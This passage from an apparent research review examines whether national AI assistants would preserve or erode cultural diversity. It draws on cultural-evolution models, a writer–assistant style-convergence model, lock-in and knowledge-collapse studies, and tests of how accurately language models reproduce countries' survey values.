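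Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the model. Even if the model is right, the number of learners matters much less for large countries, because the formula uses its logarithm. Splitting 100 million learners into ten isolated countries of 10 million would lower the positive part of the formula from 19.0β to 16.7β. For an isolated community of 10,000, it would be only 9.8β. So a small language group would lose the most if its own assistant cut it off from what others know, and gain the most if the assistant translated that knowledge.

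### Why partly separate groups can do better

Henrich's model measures everyone on a single scale of skill. In practice, technology develops along many lines, and inventors often combine things from different lines, as when someone joined a screw to a lever to make a bench vise. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested whether groups that share everything lose the variety needed for such combinations.

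In one experiment, 144 students in Montpellier played a computer game in groups of six. Players combined ingredients, three at a time, into a remedy for a virtual virus. The best combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths. A player could reach the third level of either path alone, but nobody could reach the fourth without third-level ingredients from both.

In half of the groups, all six players saw everyone's recipes and scores after each of the 72 rounds. The other groups were split into three pairs. For the first 36 rounds, these players saw only their partner's results, then they took turns visiting another pair for three rounds.

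| Share of groups that reached the third level | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| On path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| On path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| On both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups were ahead at first because a good recipe reached all six players at once. But players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two rounds of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed one path, and starting over on the other would have lowered its scores. On average, these groups stopped finding better remedies after 35 rounds. Two of the partly connected groups failed in a similar way. Their pairs had started on different paths, but when the pairs met, the lower-scoring one switched.

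The game was ideal for copying success because players could see every recipe and its exact score. Its design also guaranteed that separation would help, because it required ingredients from both paths. Derex and Boyd discuss an earlier experiment in which better-connected groups did better. Its players searched a map and could jump from any point to any other, so a group stuck on a poor solution could still escape.

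Players also could not forget anything, though small isolated groups may well do so. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) added this risk in a simulation of 600 agents. Agents invent new items, copy members of their own group with some errors, and occasionally visit another group. Complex items are harder to copy, so a small group easily loses them. The researchers varied how many different items an agent must know before it can improve on a complex one.

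| How much invention depends on variety | Items needed to improve on an item of complexity 5 | Division that produced the most complex items |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | One group of 600 |
| Weakly | 8 | Five groups of 120 |
| Strongly | 13 | Ten groups of 60 |

Sixty groups of ten never did best, because they could not keep their inventions. When invention depended strongly on variety, ten groups did worse the more often agents visited each other, because ideas spread before the groups could develop different ones. Derex and colleagues suggest that Europe's political divisions may have helped its industrial revolution in this way, though they say many other things probably contributed.

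The best number of groups depends on the simulation's settings, so it can't be used to estimate how many national assistants the world should have. The finding about when groups should share ideas may apply more widely. In a simulation by Gabora (2008), in *Modeling Cultural Dynamics*, a border that slowly opened let each side develop its own solutions before the two shared the best ones. Adding a leader whose actions everyone could see improved the population's actions but made them less varied, and the loss of variety was smaller with several leaders. If assistants act like such leaders, several national assistants would preserve more variety than one shared assistant, provided they recommend different things.

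### When AI narrows what people try

AI can also reduce variety within each group. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends Henrich's model to people who learn with AI. Some use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing the work themselves. Others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the work. The researchers assume that both uses bring learners closer to the best person's skill and make their results more alike, and that substitution has the larger effect on both. In their main comparison, complementary use cuts the typical error (α) by 20% and the spread (β) by 5%, while substitution cuts both by half.

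Henrich's formula shows what follows if 1,000 people all learn the same way, with α = 1 and β = 0.5 before any AI.

| | Average shortfall from the best person | Gain in average skill per step |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.71 | 2.74 |
| AI as a complement | 0.53 | 2.76 |
| AI as a substitute | 0.36 | 1.37 |

Substitution is best for each individual but worst for the group. Everyone gets close to the best person's skill, but hardly anyone gets far ahead, so the next generation has a less skilled person to copy. In the simulations, populations that began with a few substitute users were ahead at first, but those that began with complementary users overtook them after 18 generations.

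For a harder skill (α/β = 8), however, 1,000 learners without AI slowly lose the skill. Substitution halves the rate of loss because it halves both parts of the formula. Complementary use turns the loss into a gain because it reduces errors much more than it reduces variety. A small community might therefore use AI to save a craft it would otherwise forget.

In this model, payoff-biased copying spreads the wrong use of AI. People see that substitute users are more skilled and imitate them, and in a population without groups, only substitution survives. Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 agents into three groups. Agents learned skills only within their group but could copy ways of using AI from anyone. If they mostly copied their own group, complementary users had time to build an advantage, and people in other groups began to imitate their more skilled group. This is a form of selection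 between groups that doesn't require any group to die out.

Complementary use spread only when the boundaries between groups were strong. In one run, it won when agents looked within their own group 85% of the time, but over 100 runs with other settings it spread only above about 90%. Ways of using AI probably cross borders more easily than that, since they spread through software and international companies. National assistants would not necessarily slow them down, because people in every country could still hand over their writing, just to different assistants.

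Zhong and colleagues recommend training several specialised models on more varied data, but their simulation doesn't test this advice because it contains only one general AI. They acknowledge that the simulation lacks strong empirical support, and it also relies on Henrich's disputed assumption that everyone copies the best person. Even if the advice is sound, national assistants would follow only half of it. They could keep countries on different paths, as in Derex and Boyd's game, but make people within each country more alike and so less likely to improve on what they have.

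### Hanson's worry about a single world culture

Copying success works only while some society is doing better than the rest. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that the world is running out of alternatives. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine or disease soon destroyed any culture that adopted harmful norms, and its neighbours took over. Nations then absorbed these cultures, and national elites have since merged into something like a single world culture. People are also richer, healthier and more peaceful, so cultures now rarely die.

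Hanson worries about norms that are hard to change alone, such as those about marriage and children, but not about technology or business methods, which individuals and firms can vary by themselves and which are improving at record rates. Activists keep changing such norms, and little now corrects a change for the worse. Hanson calls this cultural drift, which is much broader than the random drift of the earlier models. The main evidence is falling birth rates. Hanson expects that if they continue to fall, population will shrink and innovation will stop, until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, replace everyone else.

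Countries' average values have been diverging, so whole nations are not merging into one culture. Hanson claims that elites are merging, and the link between education and Western values makes this more plausible. But if elites differ from the rest of their countries, there is still plenty of cultural variety for selection to act on.

The forecast about innovation is also doubtful. It relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Boyd's view that universities and other institutions have made innovation less dependent on population, and Hanson's reply that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts that it will arrive in time, within 50 to 100 years. The essay calls this doubt pessimistic, and AI progress since then has strengthened that objection.

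Even if Hanson is right about the problem, selection between nations would be a poor remedy. Selection through birth rates is slow, since a group of 300,000 that doubled every twenty years would have fewer than ten million members after a century and almost ten billion after three. Faster selection has usually meant violence. Simulations by Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz (2002) suggest that conflict between groups may help explain how behaviour that benefits the group became common. Defeated people don't have to die for this to work. They can disband and join the winners, as *Model 11*, another chapter of the tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, notes, but they still lose their own society.

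Hanson concedes that reviving war, poverty and disease would do severe harm, and that splitting the world into insular groups would be hard to enforce and would hurt innovation. Copying successful societies is a far gentler way to correct bad norms, but it makes societies more alike, which leaves fewer alternatives to copy. National AI assistants could slow this loss of variety if they preserved differences in norms about family and work, not just in how people write emails. They would preserve a few hundred cultures at most, and people would still need to see which were doing better.

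Separation also makes cooperation harder. *Paradox of diversity* describes innovation as the product of a "collective brain" of connected people, and finds that diversity can harm it as well as help it. People with different ideas can combine them only if they understand and trust each other. An assistant that translates well could remove much of the language difficulty that, for example, North Korean refugees face in the South. It would help less with differences over what is fair or respectful, which can make a reasonable refusal look like bad faith. Such misunderstandings might end a project between colleagues, and between governments they could make trade agreements harder to reach and disputes more likely to turn into conflicts. How much assistants would add to that risk is unknown.

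## A model of populations that learn from AI assistants

Researchers built the models discussed so far for other purposes, and applying them here means treating assistants as migrants, broadcasters or much-copied individuals. Thejaswi and colleagues designed a model specifically for people who write with language models. In it, writers drift towards the assistant's style, and the assistant may also learn from what they write.

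### How writers and assistants change each other

The model describes a writer's style as a list of shares that add up to 100%. Someone might open 60% of emails with an apology, 30% with small talk and 10% with the request itself. The assistant's style is a list of the same kind. Each writer also has a preferred style, which never changes. In every round, the writer's actual style moves part of the way towards a target:

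target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

Here λ is uptake. A writer with λ = 0 ignores the assistant, and one with λ = 1 adopts its style completely.

There are three kinds of assistant. A fixed shared assistant has one style for everybody and never changes. A retrained shared assistant learns from its users:

new assistant = β × old assistant + (1 − β) × average of what users now write

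Retention, β, is how much of the old assistant remains after each retraining. It is unrelated to the β in Henrich's model of skill. The third kind of assistant is personalised. Each user has a separate one, which takes a share ρ of its new material from that user and the rest from everyone.

In all three cases, styles eventually settle. A writer whose style has stopped changing has reached the target. Two users of one shared assistant have the same second term in their targets, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

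difference in style = (1 − λ) × difference in preference

This holds with or without retraining, as long as both writers have the same λ. Personalised assistants differ from each other by ρ times the difference between their users' styles, so

difference in style = (1 − λ) × difference in preference + λρ × difference in style

which gives

difference in style = (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) × difference in preference

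The table shows two writers whose preferred levels of indirectness are 3 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, with λ = 0.5.

| | Prefers 3 | Prefers 7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shared assistant whose drafts score 4 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Retrained shared assistant | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Personalised assistants (ρ = 2/3) | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 |

Retraining changes where the two writers end up, but not how far apart they are. If ρ = 1, each assistant learns only from its own user, and both writers go back to their preferred styles.

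Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers with randomly chosen preferences and levels of uptake. Diversity began at about 0.175 on their scale. It fell to 0.057 with a retrained shared assistant. With personalised assistants, it fell to 0.095 at ρ = 2/3 but ended at 0.171, almost where it started, at ρ = 1. The personalised runs reached their lowest diversity after about five rounds and then partly recovered, because every assistant began as a copy of the same model and only later adapted to its user. National assistants built on one base model might behave similarly. If so, studies done soon after launch would overstate the lasting loss of diversity.

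The results concern style, and people can write alike while thinking differently. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared code that people submitted to programming contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The code became more alike in its wording, and more contestants used 42 wherever a program needs an arbitrary starting number, but their strategies for solving the problems did not converge. Wording and strategy are unusually easy to separate in code, because a contest score shows whether a strategy works regardless of how the code is written. Ways of refusing a boss's request have no such score, so wording and norms may be harder to separate there.

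### Conforming more than is good for the group

Uptake is partly a choice. In a second version of the model, writers choose λ by weighing three things: the benefit b of sounding like the assistant, because readers find its style clear and polished; the cost c of departing from their own preferred style; and the value θ of sounding different from other people. If these are the same for everyone and b is greater than θ, each writer does best with

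λ = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c)

The formula for the level that is best for the whole group has 2θ in place of θ (or the level is zero, if b is less than 2θ), because each writer's distinctive style also makes everybody else's stand out more, and nobody takes that benefit into account. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose λ = 2/3, although they would all be better off at 1/2. Their styles end up a third as far apart as their preferences, when half as far would have been best. People who refuse to use the assistant are also worse off, because their own styles stand out less when there is less variety around them.

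If nobody values sounding different, θ is zero and there is no loss. Standard forms of address in business letters may be like this.

The argument works better for individuals than for nations because it assumes that one writer's departures from the assistant's style are unrelated to another's. But Japanese employees who find an American assistant too blunt nearly all depart from its style in the same direction. Thejaswi and colleagues show in an appendix that when two writers share quirks, one can make the other more distinctive by conforming. The values of b, c and θ are also assumed, and no experiment has measured them for email.

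### From writers to countries

Thejaswi and colleagues do not divide their writers into countries. The extension that follows does, and it is not part of their paper.

Give each country its own assistant, retrained on what people now write, with the style

assistant = world average + κ × (country's average − world average)

The contrast factor, κ, measures how strongly the assistant reproduces what is distinctive about the country. At κ = 0 the assistant erases these differences, so every country in effect uses the same assistant. At κ = 1 it reproduces them exactly, and at κ = 1.5 it exaggerates them by half.

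Let D be how far a country's average preference lies from the world average, and d how far its actual average style lies from it once everything has settled. If uptake is the same everywhere, the countries' departures cancel out and the world average stays where people's preferences put it. Averaging the targets of everyone in the country then gives

d = (1 − λ)D + λκd

and therefore

d = (1 − λ)/(1 − κλ) × D

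Every country's distance from the world average changes by this factor, so the distance between any two countries does too. Two people in the same country share an assistant, so the distance between them shrinks to 1 − λ times its previous size, whatever κ is. The contrast factor plays the same role for a country as ρ does for a single user.

The survey average for cultural F_ST is 0.08, so if the total variance is 100 units, 8 lie between countries and 92 within them. With λ = 0.5, distances within countries halve. Variance depends on squared distances, so the variance within countries falls to a quarter, or 23 units. If κ = 1, the variance between countries stays at 8 units, and F_ST rises from 0.08 to 8 ÷ 31, or about 0.26.

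| Contrast factor (κ) | Distance between countries | Distance within countries | F_ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 times the original | 0.5 times | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 times | 0.5 times | 0.13 |
| 1 | unchanged | 0.5 times | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 2 times | 0.5 times | 0.58 |

Countries move apart only in the last row. In the second row, the gap between their averages shrinks by a third, but F_ST still rises because people within each country converge even faster.

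The distance doubles in the last row because the assistant exaggerates the national style, users adopt part of the exaggeration, and the next version, trained on what they now write, exaggerates that in turn. If users and assistant both adjust fully in each round, the distance grows to 1.25 times the original after one round and 1.44 after two, and approaches 2. Without retraining, an assistant that permanently exaggerated the country's original style by half would increase the distance to only 1.25 times the original, for an F_ST of about 0.35. Retraining matters much less if the assistant understates the national style. At κ = 0.5, the distance settles at 0.67 times the original with retraining and 0.75 times without it.

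As κλ approaches 1, the distance given by the formula grows without limit, and at κλ = 1 the formula is undefined. With λ = 0.5, this happens at κ = 2, where each round adds half of the original distance and the growth never stops. Real styles can't diverge forever, since the share of emails that contain an apology, for example, can't exceed 100%. Either each country would reach the end of its scale, or people would start to find the drafts absurd and λ would fall.

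### When the next generation inherits the result

If preferences are fixed, a small uptake λ has only a limited effect. With λ = 0.1, a shared assistant removes only a tenth of the distance between countries, even if people use it for a century.

Preferences are partly learned, though. New employees learn what a normal email looks like by reading their colleagues' emails, which an assistant has already influenced. Suppose each generation's preferred style is whatever the previous generation ended up writing. A shared assistant then multiplies the distance between countries by 1 − λ in each generation. With λ = 0.1, the distance after ten generations is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 times the original.

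| Contrast factor (κ) | Distance between countries after ten generations | Distance within countries | F_ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 times the original | 0.35 times | 0.08 |
| 1 | unchanged | 0.35 times | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 1.77 times | 0.35 times | 0.69 |

For office emails, a generation might be a cohort of new staff every three years, so ten generations would take thirty years. For ideas about raising children, ten generations would take two or three centuries, and no assistant is likely to stay unchanged that long.

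The table probably overstates the loss of variety within countries. People differ in temperament, and some will be blunt or deferential whatever they grew up reading. Each generation would therefore bring back some of the variation that the last one lost.

### Slowing change and stopping it

Jansson suggests that language models could conserve today's norms and values, partly because their output influences the text that later models learn from. In a further extension of the population model, whether this feedback would keep norms from changing depends on how the assistant is updated.

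Suppose a country's preferred style moves steadily by v points per round, perhaps because younger people dislike formality. With a retrained assistant, everyone's style eventually moves at speed v as well, but it trails behind what people prefer. The version people use in any round lags v/(1 − β) behind what they are writing now. If β = 0.8, for example, it reflects what people were writing five rounds ago on average. Let L be the distance by which people's writing trails their preferences. The assistant trails those preferences by L + v/(1 − β), and users give it a weight of λ, so

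L = λ × [L + v/(1 − β)]

L = λv/((1 − λ)(1 − β))

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, writing trails preferences by 5v, which means that every change arrives five rounds late. With λ = 0.1, it arrives about half a round late. Either way, it does arrive. (The formula assumes that people adjust to their target at once. Slower habits would add to the delay.)

If the assistant is frozen (β = 1), people's writing is a mixture of a moving preference and a fixed draft, so it moves at (1 − λ)v. At λ = 0.5, their style changes half as fast as their preferences, and the distance between what they write and what they prefer keeps growing.

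The surveys of what parents value in children show how this could affect the differences between countries. Australians were 7 points more likely than Pakistanis to name obedience in the first survey and 31 points less likely in the last. If frozen national assistants had kept repeating the first answers, and people had given those answers half the weight, Australians would have ended 12 points behind. Hong Kong and Canada converged to within 5 points on responsibility, but with the same assistants they would have ended 14.5 points apart.

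Frozen assistants could stop change if people also inherited their preferences. Suppose children start from what their parents write, and each generation wants to move v points further. The frozen draft's pull grows as preferences move away from it, and at a distance of v/λ it cancels each generation's new movement. Change therefore stops at a distance equal to ten generations' movement if λ = 0.1, or two generations' movement if λ = 0.5.

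Real assistants are somewhere between frozen and fully retrained. Developers release new versions often, but β could still be high because most of the text available for training is old. Developers may also train an assistant to follow written principles that they leave unchanged for years, which would freeze part of its behaviour while the rest changed with its users.

### The lock-in hypothesis

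Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the feedback loop between people and language models will eventually make a population confident in false beliefs that are hard to dislodge.

Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate some unknown number. In each round, every user makes a noisy measurement and tells the AI what they currently believe. The AI combines these beliefs and announces the result, which users treat as independent evidence. But it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. If the AI gives each user's belief a weight of t₁ and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of t₂, the group settles on a wrong answer whenever

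(N − 1) × t₁ × t₂ > 1

Below this threshold, everyone eventually finds the right answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 cross it. The threshold looks very easy to cross for an assistant with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that trust probably falls as groups grow, since a poll of millions may sway someone less than a conversation with five friends. The model also has nothing that would reveal the double counting, such as a fact-checker or an AI that can test a claim without asking people.

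Questions of custom may have no true value to miss, but the false impression of independent support still arises. A manager who asks an assistant whether staff should apologise when they request leave may be told that most people do, partly because the assistant has been writing those apologies.

The researchers then simulated the process in ordinary language. The small model GPT-4.1-Nano played both one hundred agents and an authority. The agents held opinions from an online debating forum on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted the authority, which had only summarised their own views. On all four topics, the agents' opinions became much more alike and ended up near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

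An averaging model like that of Thejaswi and colleagues would have predicted agreement in the middle. The extremes may therefore arise because language models exaggerate opinions when they rewrite them, an effect the averaging model leaves out. They could also be an artifact of using one small model to play every agent. The agents were instructed to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

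The third piece of evidence comes from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 real users had with OpenAI's GPT models through one website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how closely related they were, focusing on those about morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster after each new version of the model, because that version has learned from more recent human text.

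The results were mixed. Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes for which there was data, but for one of the three, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant decline. Among the most active 1% of users, diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but the decline was significant on only two.

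Even the clearer results have other possible explanations. A new version may be better at some tasks and attract different requests, and the researchers say they do not know why the drops occurred. People also type what they need help with, which may be weak evidence of what they believe. The analysis also did not compare countries. An experiment that randomly varied the assistant's answers over many months would provide much better evidence, and Qiu and colleagues propose such trials. The current data gives some reason to take the loop seriously, but no reason to think it has fixed anyone's values in place.

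### When people stop finding things out

A related group of models describes what happens to knowledge when people copy from an AI that copies from them. In 1988, Alan Rogers showed that easy copying may not help a population in a changing world, a result known as Rogers' paradox. Copying helps while others are checking what works, but as more people copy, fewer check, until copiers do no better than those who find out for themselves. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI that anyone could copy without effort and that matched the population's average behaviour in the previous step. In the long run, about 58% of people had adapted to their surroundings, the same as when everyone learned alone. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), a later version of the model avoids the paradox if people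 find out for themselves whenever a copied answer fails.

A community's shared knowledge can also shrink. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that effort to learn produces both personal and shared knowledge. Someone who studies investing, for example, learns what suits their own situation and adds a little to what the community knows about finance. When an accurate AI supplies the personal advice, people study less and the shared knowledge decays. In the worst case, general knowledge disappears. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once the AI meets their immediate needs.

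The two economic models of this kind seem to support opposite conclusions about national assistants. In the collapse model, people share general knowledge only within their own "island", and pooling more of it always helps, which is an argument against separate assistants that know only their own country. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that specialised local assistants are always better than none, and that replacing them with a single global one makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

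The second result assumes that each of its two islands has first-hand information about a different topic. People on the other island start with an uninformed belief about that topic and still pass it on, so a source that learns only from the informed island is bound to help. This assumption is realistic for local hospitals or dialects but less so for physics. A national assistant could do well in both models if it relied on local people for local matters and on everyone for the rest.

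The same paper finds that a global assistant improves accuracy reliably only if it is retrained slowly, because one retrained quickly keeps feeding people's existing distortions back to them. But the paper's model assumes that the truth is fixed. When norms are changing, slow retraining means a high β and therefore a longer delay.

### Contact, rejection and unequal use

Thejaswi and colleagues leave out every influence on style other than the assistant, such as colleagues, books and television. To add foreign contact to the extension for countries, suppose people give the world's average style a weight of 0.1 and reduce the weight on their own preference by the same amount. Without any assistant, the distance between countries then settles at 0.9 times what preferences alone would produce. With accurate national assistants (κ = 1) and λ = 0.5, it settles at 0.8 times. The assistants learn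 from writing that foreign contact has already influenced and pass that influence on, so even a perfectly accurate national assistant would make countries slightly more alike than they would be without AI.

Contact within a country also matters, because the assistant can influence people who never use it. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) point out in *Technohybridism* that machine-written phrases can spread from person to person even if no model is retrained. They also insist on separating changes that AI causes from those that would have happened anyway, which is difficult when users and non-users read each other's emails.

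Some people will reject the assistant. If they ignore it, their λ is 0. If they try to sound unlike it, their λ is negative, and a shared assistant pushes them further apart. Rejection may also depend on how foreign the drafts seem. In that case, a shared assistant could unite most people and leave the rest where they were, as strong media do in Axelrod's model.

Uptake will also differ between countries, although the extension assumes it is the same. Suppose two equally large countries prefer indirectness scores of 4 and 6 and share one retrained assistant. If λ is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second, the assistant ends up at 4.4, and the countries at 4.08 and 4.72. The country that relies on the assistant less has more influence on it, because its people keep writing in their own way and the assistant learns from them. This assumes that both countries supply equal amounts of training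 text, which is rarely true.

A shared assistant can even create a difference between countries that had none. If two countries both prefer a score of 6 and a fixed assistant writes at 4, the country with λ = 0.1 settles at 5.8 and the country with λ = 0.5 settles at 5. The same could happen within one country, between office staff who draft every message with the assistant and builders who rarely use it.

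## How accurately AI models reproduce a culture

Whether national assistants would make countries more alike depends largely on the contrast factor, κ, which is below 1 if an assistant shrinks national differences and above 1 if it exaggerates them. Researchers rarely report κ, but many have compared models' answers and writing with those of real populations, and these comparisons give a rough idea of its value.

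### Ways to make a model culture-specific

Developers can add local material at any stage of training a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on example questions with good answers, and alignment training uses judgements of which answers are better. Developers also train many recent models on reasoning problems.

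Adding local text to pretraining changes a model the most, because the model learns most of its facts and turns of phrase at that stage. It is also expensive, and later stages may dilute the effect. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from public datasets by whether they had any cultural content, such as a question about a festival. They found such content in 65% of pretraining samples, 12% of fine-tuning examples, 18% of alignment data and under 1% of reasoning problems.

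These figures probably exaggerate the drop. The researchers labelled whole web documents from the pretraining data but only the users' prompts from the later stages, and a long document has more room for a cultural reference. They also sampled small languages heavily. But the share also fell within the humanities and arts, from 88% in pretraining to 49% in fine-tuning and 36% in alignment data, so the growing amount of maths and code in later stages can't fully explain the drop.

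Fine-tuning on local material is much cheaper. Developers can describe a survey respondent, such as a married woman of 40 from Rabat, and train the model to answer as she did. This teaches the model which opinions are common in Morocco, but not how Moroccans write to their bosses. Conversations written by local people could teach both, but they are scarce. Volunteers wrote one such collection, the Aya Dataset, in their own languages. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 68% of the Aya samples they labelled, but the whole dataset has only about 204,000 examples, a tenth as many as the general fine-tuning dataset they examined.

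Developers can also ask local people to rate answers. Usually a second model learns to predict these ratings, and the assistant is then trained to get high scores from it. This works best when raters agree. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each answer to a set of open-ended questions. Scoring models matched people's ratings less well where raters' tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar quality overall. An assistant trained this way may learn a compromise between tastes, or the taste of whichever group supplied the most raters.

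The easiest way to make a model reflect a culture is to name the country in the prompt. This doesn't change the model, so prompting can only draw on what the model learned in training.

### Naming the country

The most direct evidence on κ comes from *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026). They asked four 2026 models (Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten World Values Survey questions. They then placed the estimates and the real answers on a map with one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression values.

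The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of this map. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. The models were most accurate for Iran and least accurate for Thailand, and four of the five largest errors were for countries in East and Southeast Asia.

To see whether the models made countries too similar, the researchers divided the spread of each model's 40 country positions by the spread of the real positions. Claude's ratio was 0.65 on the traditional–secular axis and 0.88 on the survival–self-expression axis. Qwen's ratio on the survival–self-expression axis was 0.77. The other five ratios did not differ significantly from 1.

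These ratios are upper estimates of κ, because a model could have the right spread while putting countries in the wrong places, for example by swapping Sweden and Jordan. κ is the ratio of spreads multiplied by the correlation between the model's positions and the real ones. If the errors that Daryani and colleagues found scatter evenly in all directions, their size suggests a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. That would put κ at about 0.8 to 0.9 where the spread was right, and near 0.6 for Claude's traditional–secular axis.

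*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) also found that answers moved towards those of the named country but fell short of them. In its plot of one open model, Gemma-4-31B, the "typical human" was among the Catholic countries of Europe. The model's answers for any one country also varied much less than real people's.

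Raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its answers more random, adds variety, but on a scale from 1 to 10 it also pulls the average towards the middle, which makes the answers for different countries more alike. Abels and colleagues therefore adjusted the probabilities so that the answers spread out while their average stayed the same. They also replaced the country's name with descriptions of individual values, taken from real people's survey answers. Together, the two changes produced more accurate averages and a realistic amount of variety. The method needs survey data from the country, and it has been tested only on survey questions.

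#### How far to trust survey tests

A model's answers can depend on how a question is laid out. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 survey questions and varied only the format. The options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the other way round, and the models replied with either a number or the full text. These changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1), so reversing the options could make a model's answers seem closer to those of a different country.

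Khan and colleagues also found that a model's closeness to a culture on some values did not reliably predict its closeness on others. For example, a model that accurately reproduces Egyptian views on religion could still misrepresent Egyptian views on trust.

Their models date from about 2024 and had to pick a single option for each answer. Daryani and colleagues instead asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option and averaged ten attempts. They cite a test of this approach in which the percentages obtained before and after rewording the prompt had correlations above 0.96. The newer measurements are therefore probably steadier, though a high correlation would not reveal a small shift in the same direction everywhere.

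Daryani and colleagues also review studies of how a prompt's language affects a model's values. Switching languages does not consistently make those values less Western, and naming the country in the prompt tends to work better. A Japanese interface alone would therefore not reliably give an assistant Japanese values.

### Tuning on survey answers

One might expect fine-tuning to bring κ closer to 1. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tested its effect on six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used World Values Survey answers from 14 countries: Australia, Bolivia, China, Cyprus, Jordan, Morocco, New Zealand, Nigeria, Russia, Serbia, Tajikistan, Tunisia, Uruguay and the United States.

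The training examples came from 20 people per country, who had answered 31 questions on matters such as trust, immigration, religion and elections. The researchers then tested the models on descriptions of 80 other people per country, giving each person's region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. They scored two things from 0 to 100:

- **Alignment:** how closely the model's answers matched those of the people it was imitating.
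- **Diversity:** how much the model's answers differed between people from different countries.

| | Before tuning | After tuning | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
| Answers matching the most common human choice | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% | 50% |
| Different options chosen per question | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |

Alignment rose in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but their answers became much less diverse. The tuned models had mostly learned to give one popular answer to each question, whoever they were meant to represent. Sometimes they gave an unpopular answer instead. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of real respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models gave "not very much" every time.

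The diversity score combines differences between countries with differences among people within them, so it doesn't give κ directly. It does set an upper limit on κ, because the gap between two countries' average answers can't be larger than the average gap between a person from one and a person from the other. On a typical question, this means countries were at most 0.5 points apart in the least varied tuned model and 10.6 points apart in the most varied. If the real averages were 20 points apart, κ would be at most about 0.03 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

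The answers must also have varied very little within each country, since the models used little more than one option per question. An assistant that knows a user's age, region and class could in principle write differently for a young woman in Casablanca and an old farmer in the Atlas Mountains, but after this kind of tuning it would usually give both the same answer.

Part of the collapse may have occurred because the researchers had each model always give its most probable answer. If a model correctly estimates that every kind of Moroccan has a 60% chance of saying yes, it will answer yes for all of them. Sampling answers according to their probabilities might have revealed more variety. However, the untuned models also gave only their most probable answers and still varied much more, although some of that variety was probably error, since they matched real people less well. The restriction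 may be fairly realistic for everyday use, because an assistant usually offers one draft.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that tuning squeezes cultural information into a small part of the network. After tuning, most models' answers relied on largely different artificial neurons, with less than 10% of the original ones still in use. They say this does not establish the cause.

Tuning had mixed effects on how well the models imitated minorities. For the group of Nigerians whom the models matched worst, tuning on all 14 countries made three models better and three worse, with Qwen2.5's score falling from 51.5 to 37.6. When the training data left out the United States and Australia, all six models imitated this group less well than before tuning.

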